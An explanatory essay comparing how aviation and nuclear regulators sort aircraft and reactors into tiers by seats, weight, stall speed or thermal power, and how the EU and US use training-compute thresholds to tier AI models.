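# Regulatory tiers in aviation and nuclear power, and compute-threshold tiers for AI

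## What is a regulatory tier, and why do regulators use them?

A regulatory tier is a class of products, facilities or developers that share the same legal duties. Regulators of dangerous technologies use tiers so that a two-seat aeroplane does not have to pass every test required of an airliner, and a university's teaching reactor does not have to meet every condition required of a nuclear power station. They usually assign tiers by something simple to measure, such as weight, number of seats or heat output. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have begun to sort artificial intelligence (AI) models in a similar way, chiefly by the amount of computation used to build them.

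Most comparisons between these fields involve two US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum safety standards for civil aircraft and approves their designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors.

### The four parts of a tier system

A tier system needs a quantity to measure, one or more thresholds (the values that separate the tiers), a list of duties for each tier, and a body that assigns each product, facility or developer to a tier and checks compliance.

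The US design rules for smaller aeroplanes, known as Part 23, show how these fit together. The quantities are seats and weight. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) limits Part 23 to aeroplanes with 19 or fewer passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds (about 8,600 kilograms) or less. Larger aeroplanes fall under Part 25, the stricter rules for airliners and other transport aeroplanes. The duties are design standards. The maker must show, for instance, how the aeroplane behaves when it stalls. The FAA judges the evidence and, if satisfied, issues a type certificate, its approval of the design.

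The EU's AI Act has the same structure. The quantity is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the threshold is 10^25 operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Regulators use the number of seats in an aircraft, or of operations used to train an AI model, as a proxy for danger because it is easy to measure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating a model by what it can do would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. By then, it may have done harm or a thief may have copied it. Developers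 can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

### Why regulators grade duties

Proving that a design is safe takes time and money, and requirements that are too heavy can also reduce safety. By 2016 the FAA had concluded that certifying a new Part 23 aeroplane took "excessive time and resources". An advisory committee the agency set up in 2011 reported that manufacturers commonly believed they could limit the business risk of a new design only by avoiding novel designs and test methods. The committee also identified detailed design rules as a major barrier to fitting safety improvements to aircraft already in service.

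The possible harm varies enormously. A crash can kill two people aboard a two-seater and several hundred aboard an airliner. Reactors differ far more. The smallest teaching reactors produce a few watts of heat, and a large power reactor produces around three billion. A single standard strict enough for airliners and large power reactors would end most activity involving small aircraft and teaching reactors, and a standard lenient enough to avoid this would be reckless for the larger ones. Under what nuclear regulators call the graded approach, the strictness of a requirement should match the hazard of the facility. The FAA describes a "safety continuum", in which it weighs an acceptable level of safety against the burden on society of achieving it.

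Economists have a separate argument for tiers, based on the size of the firm rather than the size of the danger. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they cause, where collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the agency. It shows that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can, under certain circumstances, leave some parties better off and nobody worse off. A fixed compliance cost is larger per unit for a firm that sells less. For example, a $10 million test programme adds $10,000 to the cost of each aircraft for a maker that sells a thousand, but $500,000 for a maker that sells twenty.

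The two arguments can conflict, since a small firm can make a very dangerous product. Computation is appealing as a measure for AI partly because it seems to satisfy both. Heim and Koessler point out that the number of operations rises with the cost of training, so a threshold applies to companies that can afford the paperwork. They argue that the number of operations also rises with what the model can do.

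A lighter tier may leave passengers less safe. *Safety Standards on Small Passenger Aircraft* (1984), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the FAA's design standards and operating rules for aircraft with nine or fewer seats as "significantly less stringent" than those for larger aircraft. Yet the Airline Deregulation Act had promised passengers the same level of safety, as far as feasible, whatever the size of the carrier. The FAA has rewritten many of those rules since, but regulators who grade duties still have to accept that some people will get less protection than others.

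### The two errors a threshold makes

Any threshold on a proxy will burden some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler write that a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a proxy that correlates more closely with the danger, or a second test for the cases the threshold catches.

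The FAA made both errors with Part 23, the second while correcting the first. For decades light aeroplanes were nearly always slow and simple, so weight and engine type worked well as dividing lines. Then manufacturers began to build light aeroplanes that were fast and complicated. The old lines grouped these with simple aeroplanes, so the FAA added stricter standards to Part 23, many of them taken from the rules for airliners. Some of these standards also applied to simple aeroplanes, even though most of those carry few people and put few at risk. The FAA's 2016 revision kept the outer limits of 19 seats and 19,000 pounds but replaced the weight and engine divisions within them with divisions based on performance and risk.

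The two errors are rarely equally harmful. If a developer above the line only has to send a notice and run some tests, catching a harmless model wastes a little effort, while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. That favours a low threshold with light initial duties. Heim and Koessler recommend something close to this. They would have regulators use the number of operations as an "initial filter" to choose which models to look at, then use test results to decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. They would also allow precautionary safeguards at the line, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. The case for a low threshold is weaker when the duties are heavier. A threshold that determined whether a company may build a model at all would have to be much more accurate.

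### Hazard and risk

So far, "dangerous" has covered both hazard and risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. A reactor full of spent fuel presents the same hazard whether it has one cooling system or three, but the risk is lower with three because a release of radioactive material is less likely.

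Weight, seat count and heat output help regulators estimate how many people an accident could hurt and how much energy or radioactive material it could release. They are much less useful for estimating the probability of an accident, which depends on design, maintenance and the people in charge. This suits a tier system quite well, because regulators can use these proxies to sort cases by potential severity, then require applicants in each tier to show that a severe accident is unlikely.

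For AI, more steps connect the measured quantity to the harm. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm if people misuse it or it malfunctions. How likely that harm is depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call the number of operations a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

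### How developers train an AI model

An AI model of the kind these rules address is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the target output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Bengio and colleagues report that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

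Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total grows with the number of weights and the amount of data. It differs from a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second for this kind of work. Running for a week at that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At the same rate, 50,000 such chips would take nearly eleven weeks to reach 10^26, the threshold in several US laws and bills. In practice they would take longer, since chips seldom run at their full rated speed. Belfield puts training compute at about 2 × 10^21 operations for OpenAI's GPT-2, released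 in 2019, and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 four years later, a ten-thousandfold rise.

Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then refine. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of medical scans. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. It also takes computation, and "reasoning" models use much of it to write out intermediate steps before they reply.

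These later stages matter for tiers because a count of pre-training operations leaves them out. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought the omission made little difference to the total, since fine-tuning typically added about 1 per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. But they also cited estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from these refinements and from extra computation during use.

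Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also complicates the count. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because the method needs a teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing models, but it can give a model trained with modest compute abilities that once required an enormous training run.

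### Who proposed the comparison

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, made an early and detailed case for treating the most advanced AI like other high-risk industries. It noted that air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking all require government permission for risky activities, and it considered a similar licence for releasing, and perhaps for developing, the most capable models. It suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify those models. It argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger.

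Belfield borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. Duties would depend on training compute, and before a very large training run the developer would submit a safety case, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. The regulator might eventually have to approve each run in advance. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal assumes more computation will keep reliably producing better models, and that it loses much of its force if algorithms improve sharply or if training no longer needs giant data centres.

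Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a recent group that treats the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for domestic safety regulation. Hatz also cites critics such as Kaushik, who objected in 2023 that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even without a close likeness, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it gives little support for copying a particular rule.

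Much of the criticism is aimed at something other than tiers. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* repeats the point about general purpose. It adds that AI has no controllable ingredient like enriched uranium, and that its strategic value increases gradually, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. These are reasons to doubt that governments can stop AI from spreading. They are weaker objections to sorting models by size, because aircraft weight also increases gradually and the FAA still sets thresholds for it. The commentary recommends the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, as one of the better models for AI governance.

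The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) is more relevant because it criticizes the nuclear regulator itself. It repeats the view of many energy analysts that concentrating authority in the Atomic Energy Commission, and after 1974 in the NRC, created a bureaucracy that slowed the construction of US power plants. It recommends that governments regulate AI as they regulate electricity, with separate rules for things such as houses and toasters. The article also attributes nuclear power's troubles to accidents and worsening public opinion, but it doesn't try to separate their effects from the regulator's.

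It is harder to decide what each tier should require. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, credit expert agencies with success in aviation and nuclear power and think the approach should not be "wholly discarded" for AI. But an aircraft maker can calculate the load on a wing, write the figure into a specification and then bend a real wing until it breaks. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training rather than design, and Judge and colleagues argue that nobody can directly analyse or audit it against a rule in the same way. A regulator could therefore place a model in the strictest tier and still not know what proof of safety to ask for.

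## How does aviation sort aircraft into design categories?

Aviation regulators can specify what proof of safety they want. To get a type certificate, a maker must work out how each system could fail, rate how severe each failure would be, and show that the worst failures are rare enough. The acceptable failure rate depends on the aeroplane. The FAA sorts aeroplanes into basic categories in its regulations and puts most of the numbers in advisory circulars, which describe one acceptable way to comply but are not law.

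### Seats, weight and speed

Part 23 covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and weighing up to 19,000 pounds, from single-seaters to fast twin-engine commuter aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* (2024) divides them into four certification levels by number of passenger seats. Level 1 is for aeroplanes with zero or one, level 2 for two to six, level 3 for seven to nine, and level 4 for ten to nineteen.

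The FAA (2024) then divides each level by speed. An aeroplane is low-speed if its operating limits are no higher than 250 knots (about 460 kilometres per hour) and Mach 0.6 (six-tenths of the speed of sound), and high-speed if it exceeds either figure. The Mach figure matters because airspeed instruments read low in thin air. Garmin, an avionics maker, pointed out during the drafting that an aeroplane showing 240 knots at 35,000 feet is flying at Mach 0.71. The FAA then reworded the definition so that an aeroplane must meet every speed limit to count as low-speed.

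The levels depend on the number of passengers, excluding flight crew. The FAA chose this measure partly because passenger numbers have "historically correlated to risk tolerance", meaning that people accept more danger for a pilot flying alone than for a cabin full of travellers. A crop-spraying aeroplane close to the weight limit, with no passenger seats, therefore falls in level 1 along with a two-seat trainer. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a trade union, objected that weight should stay in the scheme because it determines the energy of a crash. The FAA replied that it addresses the danger of a heavy level 1 aeroplane through requirements for onboard technology and rules on how pilots may fly it. This reply deals better with the likelihood of a crash than with its force.

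Two manufacturers, Air Tractor and Textron, raised the opposite objection, asking why the FAA was keeping 19,000 pounds as the boundary of Part 23 if weight was such a poor guide. Textron wanted a limit of 6,000 pounds on payload instead. The FAA replied only that the change was outside the scope of the exercise, so it kept the most consequential weight threshold in the system without having to defend it on the merits.

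### What the 2017 rewrite replaced

The FAA introduced these levels in its 2016 revision of Part 23, which took effect in August 2017. For new designs, the revision merged the normal, utility, acrobatic and commuter categories into a single normal category, and replaced the old divisions by weight and engine type with seat levels and speed classes. Dividing aircraft by engine type had become awkward because the old rules assumed piston or turbine engines, and companies were starting to design electric aeroplanes.

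Brazil's aviation authority proposed that the FAA divide aircraft by stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wings can still hold an aircraft up. Its reasons were that stall speed bears on loss of control and that a manufacturer can't reduce it just by declaring a lower figure, as it can with top speed. The FAA rejected the proposal because some aircraft then in development could land very slowly, or even vertically, yet cruise faster than 250 knots, and a stall-speed line would have grouped them with simple aeroplanes. The FAA also dropped its own idea of a "simple" class below level 1 after deciding that level 1 low-speed already covered it.

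Besides changing the tiers, the rewrite replaced Part 23's prescribed design details with results that a design must achieve. The maker can propose a method of showing that its design achieves them, often a standard written by an industry body such as ASTM International. Makers may still use most of the old rules as their method, except where the FAA raised the level of safety, mainly on stalls and icing. Under the old system, a novel design often needed special conditions or exemptions, which makers had to negotiate for each project. Now, once the FAA has accepted a method, later applicants can use it without arguing for it again. The FAA estimated the benefits at $27.8 million and the costs at $3.9 million.

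The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, was not reassured and cited a case in which it thought an industry standard had failed to protect against flutter, a vibration that can tear an aeroplane apart. Air Tractor said it could see little difference in the work each level would demand. The FAA replied that the top-level requirements are the same for every aeroplane in Part 23, and that the differences appear in the accepted methods of compliance. A reader of the regulation alone would therefore not learn how much more the maker of a level 4 aeroplane has to prove.

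### How rare a failure must be

For onboard systems under Part 23, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations* requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". Part 25 uses almost the same words, with the same term for each type of failure.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular for Part 25, defines the severity terms. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A hazardous failure may kill or seriously injure a few people other than the flight crew, or overload the crew so badly that they cannot be relied on to fly accurately. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload, and may injure passengers.

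The FAA's circular *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) sorts small aeroplanes into four classes, each with its own limits. The table shows the highest average probability per flight hour that the circular allows for any one failure condition.

| Class | Typical aeroplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 23, Class I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |
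| Part 23, Class II | Several piston engines, or any turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 10^-7 |
| Part 23, Class III | Piston or turbine, over 6,000 lb | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 |
| Part 23, Class IV | The former commuter category | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| Part 25 | Airliners and other transport aeroplanes | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |

The regulatory term "extremely improbable" means less than once in a million flight hours for a light piston aeroplane, and about once in a billion for an airliner, which is about a thousand times stricter. A million hours is 114 years of continuous flying.

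The classes in the table rest mainly on weight and engine type, the divisions that the rewrite removed from the regulation, but the FAA still lists the circular as active. They are different from levels 1 to 4. When an aircraft company asked in 2016 how the two schemes matched up, the FAA said there was "no direct connection". The classes are applied less strictly than a legal threshold. A piston single with a pressurised cabin, high cruising altitude and long range may have to meet Class II standards, while a simple turbine single that stalls below 61 knots can count as Class I. The maker is supposed to settle the class with the FAA early in the project.

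Nearly all of the increase in required proof occurs within Part 23, because commuter aircraft must already meet the same figures as airliners. Part 25 mostly adds stricter rules on how failures combine. Its text forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. For small aeroplanes, the same principle appears in a note to the circular's table but not in the rule itself. Part 25 also covers latent failures, which go unnoticed until something else breaks. The manufacturer must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and must meet further conditions where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could go undetected for more than one flight.

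The FAA considers a calculation by itself generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the inputs are uncertain. It also expects applicants to use engineering judgement and defend their assumptions. For some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lights, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of probability estimates. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to estimate the odds that this equipment will fail when people need it.

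Engineers can test a simple mechanism exhaustively, but complex software may have too many possible states to test or even list. The FAA therefore grades the rigour of the development process, with level A the strictest. The main system whose failure would be catastrophic needs level C software in a Class I aeroplane and level A software in a commuter aircraft. This part of aircraft certification is the closest to the problem Judge and colleagues raise about AI, and here too the regulator grades how carefully developers built the software because it cannot measure the failure rate directly.

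### Where the numbers came from

The FAA derived the Class I limit of 10^-6 per hour from a series of estimates. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours flown in restricted visibility, or 10^-4 per hour. According to accident databases, failures of the aeroplane's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, which gives 10^-5. The FAA then assumed that a light aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failures and divided the 10^-5 equally among them, leaving 10^-6 for each.

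The FAA bases the calculation on the past safety record of light aeroplanes, not on a judgement about how many deaths are acceptable, so in effect a new design must do no worse than the old fleet. The allowed probability of each catastrophic failure is lower for heavier aeroplanes because their fatal accident rate was already lower. It may also be lower for a complicated aeroplane with many more than ten ways to fail catastrophically, since each failure then gets a smaller share of the total.

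The number of people aboard explains only part of the scale. A typical single-aisle airliner has about 180 seats, 45 times as many as a four-seater. Making each catastrophic failure cause the same expected number of deaths per flight hour in both would require the failure to be 45 times rarer in the airliner, but the FAA requires it to be a thousand times rarer. Some of the gap exists because an airliner has more potential failures to add up. The rest seems to come from giving airline passengers much better protection per person than people in light aircraft, whether by decision or inherited habit.

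Looser standards for light aircraft can also be defended on safety grounds. The FAA introduced the four classes in 1999 so that owners of light aircraft could afford better electronics. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents, often because the pilot has lost track of the terrain or the weather. A moving map or terrain warning can help even if it breaks down more often than an airliner's would, but if one strict standard makes the device too expensive, the owner flies without it. The circular cites a study of Capstone, an FAA avionics programme in Alaska, as evidence that the four classes significantly improved safety and reduced accidents. Capstone was a demonstration of new equipment, so it is better evidence for the equipment than for the classes, but the argument still holds if cheaper certification puts more of that equipment into cockpits.

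### One failed instrument in two aircraft

An attitude display shows the pilot whether the wings are level and whether the nose is pointing up or down. In clear weather the pilot can also get this information by looking at the horizon, but in cloud, a pilot without it can roll into a dive without feeling it happen.

For a four-seat piston aeroplane approved to fly in cloud, the FAA's Class I guidance rates the loss of one display, with a backup still working, as a major failure, which may happen up to once in 10,000 hours. Loss of all attitude information is catastrophic and may happen at most once in a million hours. The FAA's guidance on airliner cockpits (2014) also rates the loss of every attitude display as catastrophic, but limits it to about once in a billion hours. If both pilots' main displays fail and the standby still works, the FAA rates the failure between major and hazardous,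 depending on the design.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each display fails once in 10,000 hours, that the displays fail independently, and that all are working at take-off.

A four-seater with one display would lose its attitude information at a rate of 10^-4 per hour, a hundred times the limit. With two displays, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is 10^-4 × 10^-4, or 10^-8, which is well within the limit. This agrees with the circular's advice that two independent electronic systems are generally enough for aeroplanes with fewer than ten passengers.

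On a five-hour airliner flight, each of the same two displays has a 5 × 10^-4 chance of failing before landing. The chance of losing both is therefore 2.5 × 10^-7 per flight, or 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is fifty times the airliner's limit. With a third display, the chance of losing all three is about 2.5 × 10^-11 per hour, which is within the limit.

The design passes only while its assumptions hold. If the three displays share a power supply that fails once in 100 million hours, the supply's failure rate alone is ten times the limit, and the ban on catastrophic single failures would also rule out the design. The FAA warns that a modern standby display may connect to many other parts of the aeroplane, including power supplies and sensors, and asks the maker to show that it is still independent. Hidden faults can also push the design over the limit. If mechanics check the standby only every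 2,000 hours and nobody would notice its failure in between, it will already have failed on roughly one flight in ten. The chance of losing all three displays then rises to about 5 × 10^-9 per hour, which is too high because the FAA normally accepts results only up to three times 10^-9 as being "on the order of" 10^-9.

A display that gives a false reading without warning may be worse than a blank one. In the four-seater, the FAA rates such a false reading as catastrophic because the pilot would follow the instrument into a loss of control. The same failure on one pilot's display in an airliner is rated only hazardous, presumably because the crew have other displays to compare it with. Yet the airliner's designer must meet a probability limit ten times stricter, 10^-7 instead of 10^-6.

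### MOSAIC: from weight to stall speed

In 2004, the FAA established a lighter tier below Part 23 for light-sport aircraft, intended for recreational flying. According to AVweb's *MOSAIC Expands Sport Pilot Privileges, LSA Criteria*, the main criteria were a maximum weight, generally 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), and a top speed of 120 knots. Manufacturers responded with small and sometimes flimsy aircraft. The weight limit was meant to keep the tier safe, but it discouraged stronger frames and made new safety equipment hard to add, because the extra weight counted toward the limit.

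The FAA replaced this scheme in July 2025 with the Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification rule, or MOSAIC. DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025) reports that the rule removes the weight limit and allows aeroplanes to have up to four seats. AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here* explains that the rule instead limits an aeroplane's stall speed to 61 knots with its flaps down. (Flaps are panels that a pilot extends from the wing to fly more slowly.) Under a separate limit, people with a sport pilot licence may fly only aircraft that stall at 59 knots or less with the flaps up. The FAA set the pilot rules to start in October 2025 and the certification rules to start in July 2026.

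Stall speed is a good measure of how hard an aircraft will hit the ground in a forced landing, because a pilot who keeps control can touch down at close to that speed. The energy that must be absorbed in the crash is half the mass times the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass only doubles it.

US rules class an aircraft as large if it weighs more than 5,670 kilograms, or 12,500 pounds. An aeroplane of that weight has about 2.8 megajoules of kinetic energy at 61 knots, or about 31 metres per second. A more typical four-seater of 1,100 kilograms has only about 0.5 megajoules at the same speed. An airliner of 79,000 kilograms, roughly a fully loaded Boeing 737-800, has about 194 megajoules at 70 metres per second. The airliner has 14 times the mass of the 5,670-kilogram aeroplane and 69 times the energy, and its greater speed accounts for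 the remaining factor of five.

The stall-speed limit also restrains weight indirectly. At the stall, a wing produces its maximum lift, which grows with wing area and with the square of the speed. To double an aeroplane's weight at the same stall speed, a designer must double the wing area or find a wing that produces more lift for its area. But a few kilograms of safety equipment no longer push an aircraft out of its tier.

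The energy figures are for a controlled landing. An aeroplane that hits the ground at 150 knots has six times the energy it would have at 61, whatever its stall speed. The figures also leave out fire. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel releases about 43 megajoules, so burning less than five kilograms matches the kinetic energy of the airliner in the example. A limit on landing speed deals with much of the danger from a small recreational aircraft, where the people aboard are the most likely victims, but it would be a poor way to sort airliners.

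This also helps explain why the FAA adopted stall speed as a measure for light-sport aircraft after rejecting it for Part 23. In Part 23, the FAA wanted speed to indicate how complex and demanding an aeroplane is, and stall speed would understate this for a fast aeroplane that lands slowly. For light-sport aircraft, the FAA needed to limit the consequences of a forced landing, which are less severe at a low landing speed.

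### The safety continuum

All these tiers are based on the safety continuum, the principle that "one level of safety is not appropriate for all aviation" (FAA, 2016). The requirements for light-sport aircraft are very simple. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires that a likely equipment failure not cause loss of control. It doesn't specify a probability or divide failures into major, hazardous and catastrophic.

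A new four-seat aeroplane can therefore enter the market through either of two tiers, even though aeroplanes in both might be used for the same kind of flight. The maker can seek a type certificate under Part 23 and show that each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Alternatively, the maker can keep the stall speed to 61 knots or less, meet the other light-sport conditions and pass the simpler test.

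Whether this makes flying safer depends on what the buyer would otherwise have bought. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* lists among the rule's aims making light-sport aircraft a more attractive alternative to aircraft lower on the continuum, including home-built machines, which fly on experimental certificates without meeting a full design standard. Choosing a factory-built light-sport aeroplane moves a buyer up the continuum if the alternative was a kit, but down if it was a new Part 23 aeroplane. But new type-certified aeroplanes are expensive, and many owners fly old ones, so even a move down on paper may bring a newer airframe and better instruments. The FAA is making a reasonable but uncertain prediction about what people will buy.

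### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

The stricter tiers have better accident records, but the design standard is only one of many differences between the tiers, so comparing accident rates does not isolate its effect. The FAA's historical figure for light single-engine aeroplanes in poor visibility is high, at one fatal accident per 10,000 hours, and its guidance says that aeroplanes over 6,000 pounds do better.

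The FAA says the accident rate depends on human performance, weather, operation, training, maintenance and the air traffic system as well as design. Airliners have two professional pilots, an organised maintenance department and well-equipped airports, while the owner of a four-seater may fly alone into a grass strip on a few dozen hours' practice a year. The FAA estimates that system failures caused only about a tenth of the light-aircraft accidents on which it based the 10^-6 limit. Preventing all of those failures would have cut the rate from 10 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours to 9.

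The comparison is also partly circular. The FAA based its four classes on how investigators collect accident statistics, and it set each class's permitted probabilities from that class's past record. A class with fewer accidents received a stricter limit, so its good record since then is not necessarily the result of that limit.

A fairer test would hold some of these factors constant. The same Part 23 model can fly privately or as a charter aircraft, under different operating rules. Because the design standard is the same in both roles, any difference in accident rates must come from the pilots, the maintenance and the kind of trips. Isolating the effect of the design tier would require comparing similar pilots making similar trips in aeroplanes certified to different standards. MOSAIC may eventually allow something close to this comparison, if enough owners fly new four-seaters from both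 tiers.

For now, the evidence behind MOSAIC has a similar weakness. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* (2025) bases the relaxation on 20 years of safety data. The data cover aircraft that the old rule permitted, generally no heavier than 1,320 pounds and no faster than 120 knots. They are good evidence that a light tier can work for such aircraft, but much weaker evidence about the heavier, faster four-seaters the new rule allows.

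## How does the NRC treat research reactors and power reactors differently?

The NRC separates research reactors from power reactors by purpose before it considers their size. Research reactors provide neutrons for studying materials, making medical isotopes and training students, while power reactors provide heat, usually to generate electricity. The agency's fee rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, define a power reactor as one designed to produce electrical or heat energy and licensed under certain sections of the Atomic Energy Act. The definition sets no minimum size, so a 5-megawatt reactor built to sell electricity would be a power reactor.

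Existing US research reactors, though, are also much smaller than power reactors. The NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General's Special Inquiry* describes research and test reactors that produce between 5 watts and 20 megawatts (MW) of heat. The Ginna power plant in New York State produces about 88 times as much heat as the largest of these, and Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia produces 170 times as much.

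### The instruction to regulate lightly

The NRC licenses commercial and industrial facilities under section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and facilities for medical therapy and research under section 104. In section 104's research clause, Congress directs the agency to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as will protect the public and national security and still permit varied research (quoted in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight*, 2023). Section 103 has no such clause. University operators can therefore cite section 104 to argue against any new duty that safety does not clearly require.

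The law also limits how commercial a facility can be while holding a research licence. For decades, the NRC's rules treated a facility as commercial if more than half of its annual cost went on making products or energy for sale, or on selling services other than research and training. Congress relaxed this test in 2019. A facility can now keep its research licence while recovering up to 75 per cent of the annual cost of owning and running it through such sales, with a separate cap on energy sales.

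Under the commercial test, two equally dangerous, identical reactors can fall under different sections of the Act because one sells more isotopes. That reactor then loses the benefit of the minimum-regulation clause. The test serves Congress's aim of encouraging research, rather than its other aim of limiting harm.

### What thermal power measures

Heat output is a good starting point for the second aim. When a uranium nucleus splits, it leaves fragments called fission products, most of them radioactive. Every split releases roughly the same energy, so a reactor makes fission products in proportion to its heat output. Each megawatt of heat requires about 3.1 × 10^16 splits per second.

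A running reactor builds up a stock of radioactive material such as iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. About 3 per cent of fissions lead to an atom of iodine-131, and half of any quantity decays in eight days. After some weeks of steady running, the stock stops growing because the iodine decays as fast as the reactor makes it. A 1 MW reactor then holds about 9 × 10^14 becquerels (decays per second), while a 3,400 MW reactor such as Vogtle Unit 3 holds about 3 × 10^18, or 3,400 times as much.

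That ratio applies when both reactors have run for the same time. A teaching reactor that starts with no iodine and runs for five hours builds up less than 2 per cent of its maximum stock, which raises the ratio to about 190,000. Longer-lived products such as caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, keep accumulating in the fuel, in amounts that depend on the total energy the fuel has produced.

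Fission products also keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. An hour after the end of a long run, this decay heat is still about 1 per cent of operating power. In a 3,400 MW reactor that is 34 MW, enough to boil away more than 50 tonnes of water an hour. In a 1 MW reactor it is 10 kW, which would warm a 20-cubic-metre pool by less than half a degree an hour.

Research reactors need less emergency cooling equipment than large power reactors. The NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), a rule that rewrote much of the lighter regulatory tier, counts 30 operating non-power facilities besides the country's one test reactor. In 26 of them, the core sits in a tank or pool that can carry away the decay heat without pumps. Large power reactors need an emergency core cooling system, but only two of the 30 facilities do, and only for a limited time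 after shutdown, until air alone can cool the fuel.

### The 10-megawatt line and its replacement

Until January 2025, the NRC used thermal power to divide non-power reactors into research reactors and test reactors. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a reactor counted as a test reactor if it ran above 10 MW. The threshold was 1 MW if the reactor had any of three features: liquid fuel, a loop through the core for fuel experiments, or an experimental space in the core larger than 16 square inches in cross-section. Each feature plausibly adds to the danger at a given power. For example, a fuel experiment may break the fuel on purpose, and liquid fuel has no metal casing to hold in the fission products.

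Test reactors faced stricter requirements, and still do. They must meet the siting rules written for power reactors, be reviewed by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (a panel of outside experts), and have a full environmental impact statement.

When the NRC proposed changes to its licensing rules in 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that runs the only operating test reactor, objected to the 10 MW line as "arbitrary". It asked the NRC to classify reactors by the results of accident analysis. The NRC agreed, though NIST had an obvious interest in the outcome. The agency conceded that the technical basis for both lines was "not explicitly documented" and that power alone doesn't account for the barriers radioactive material must get through to escape.

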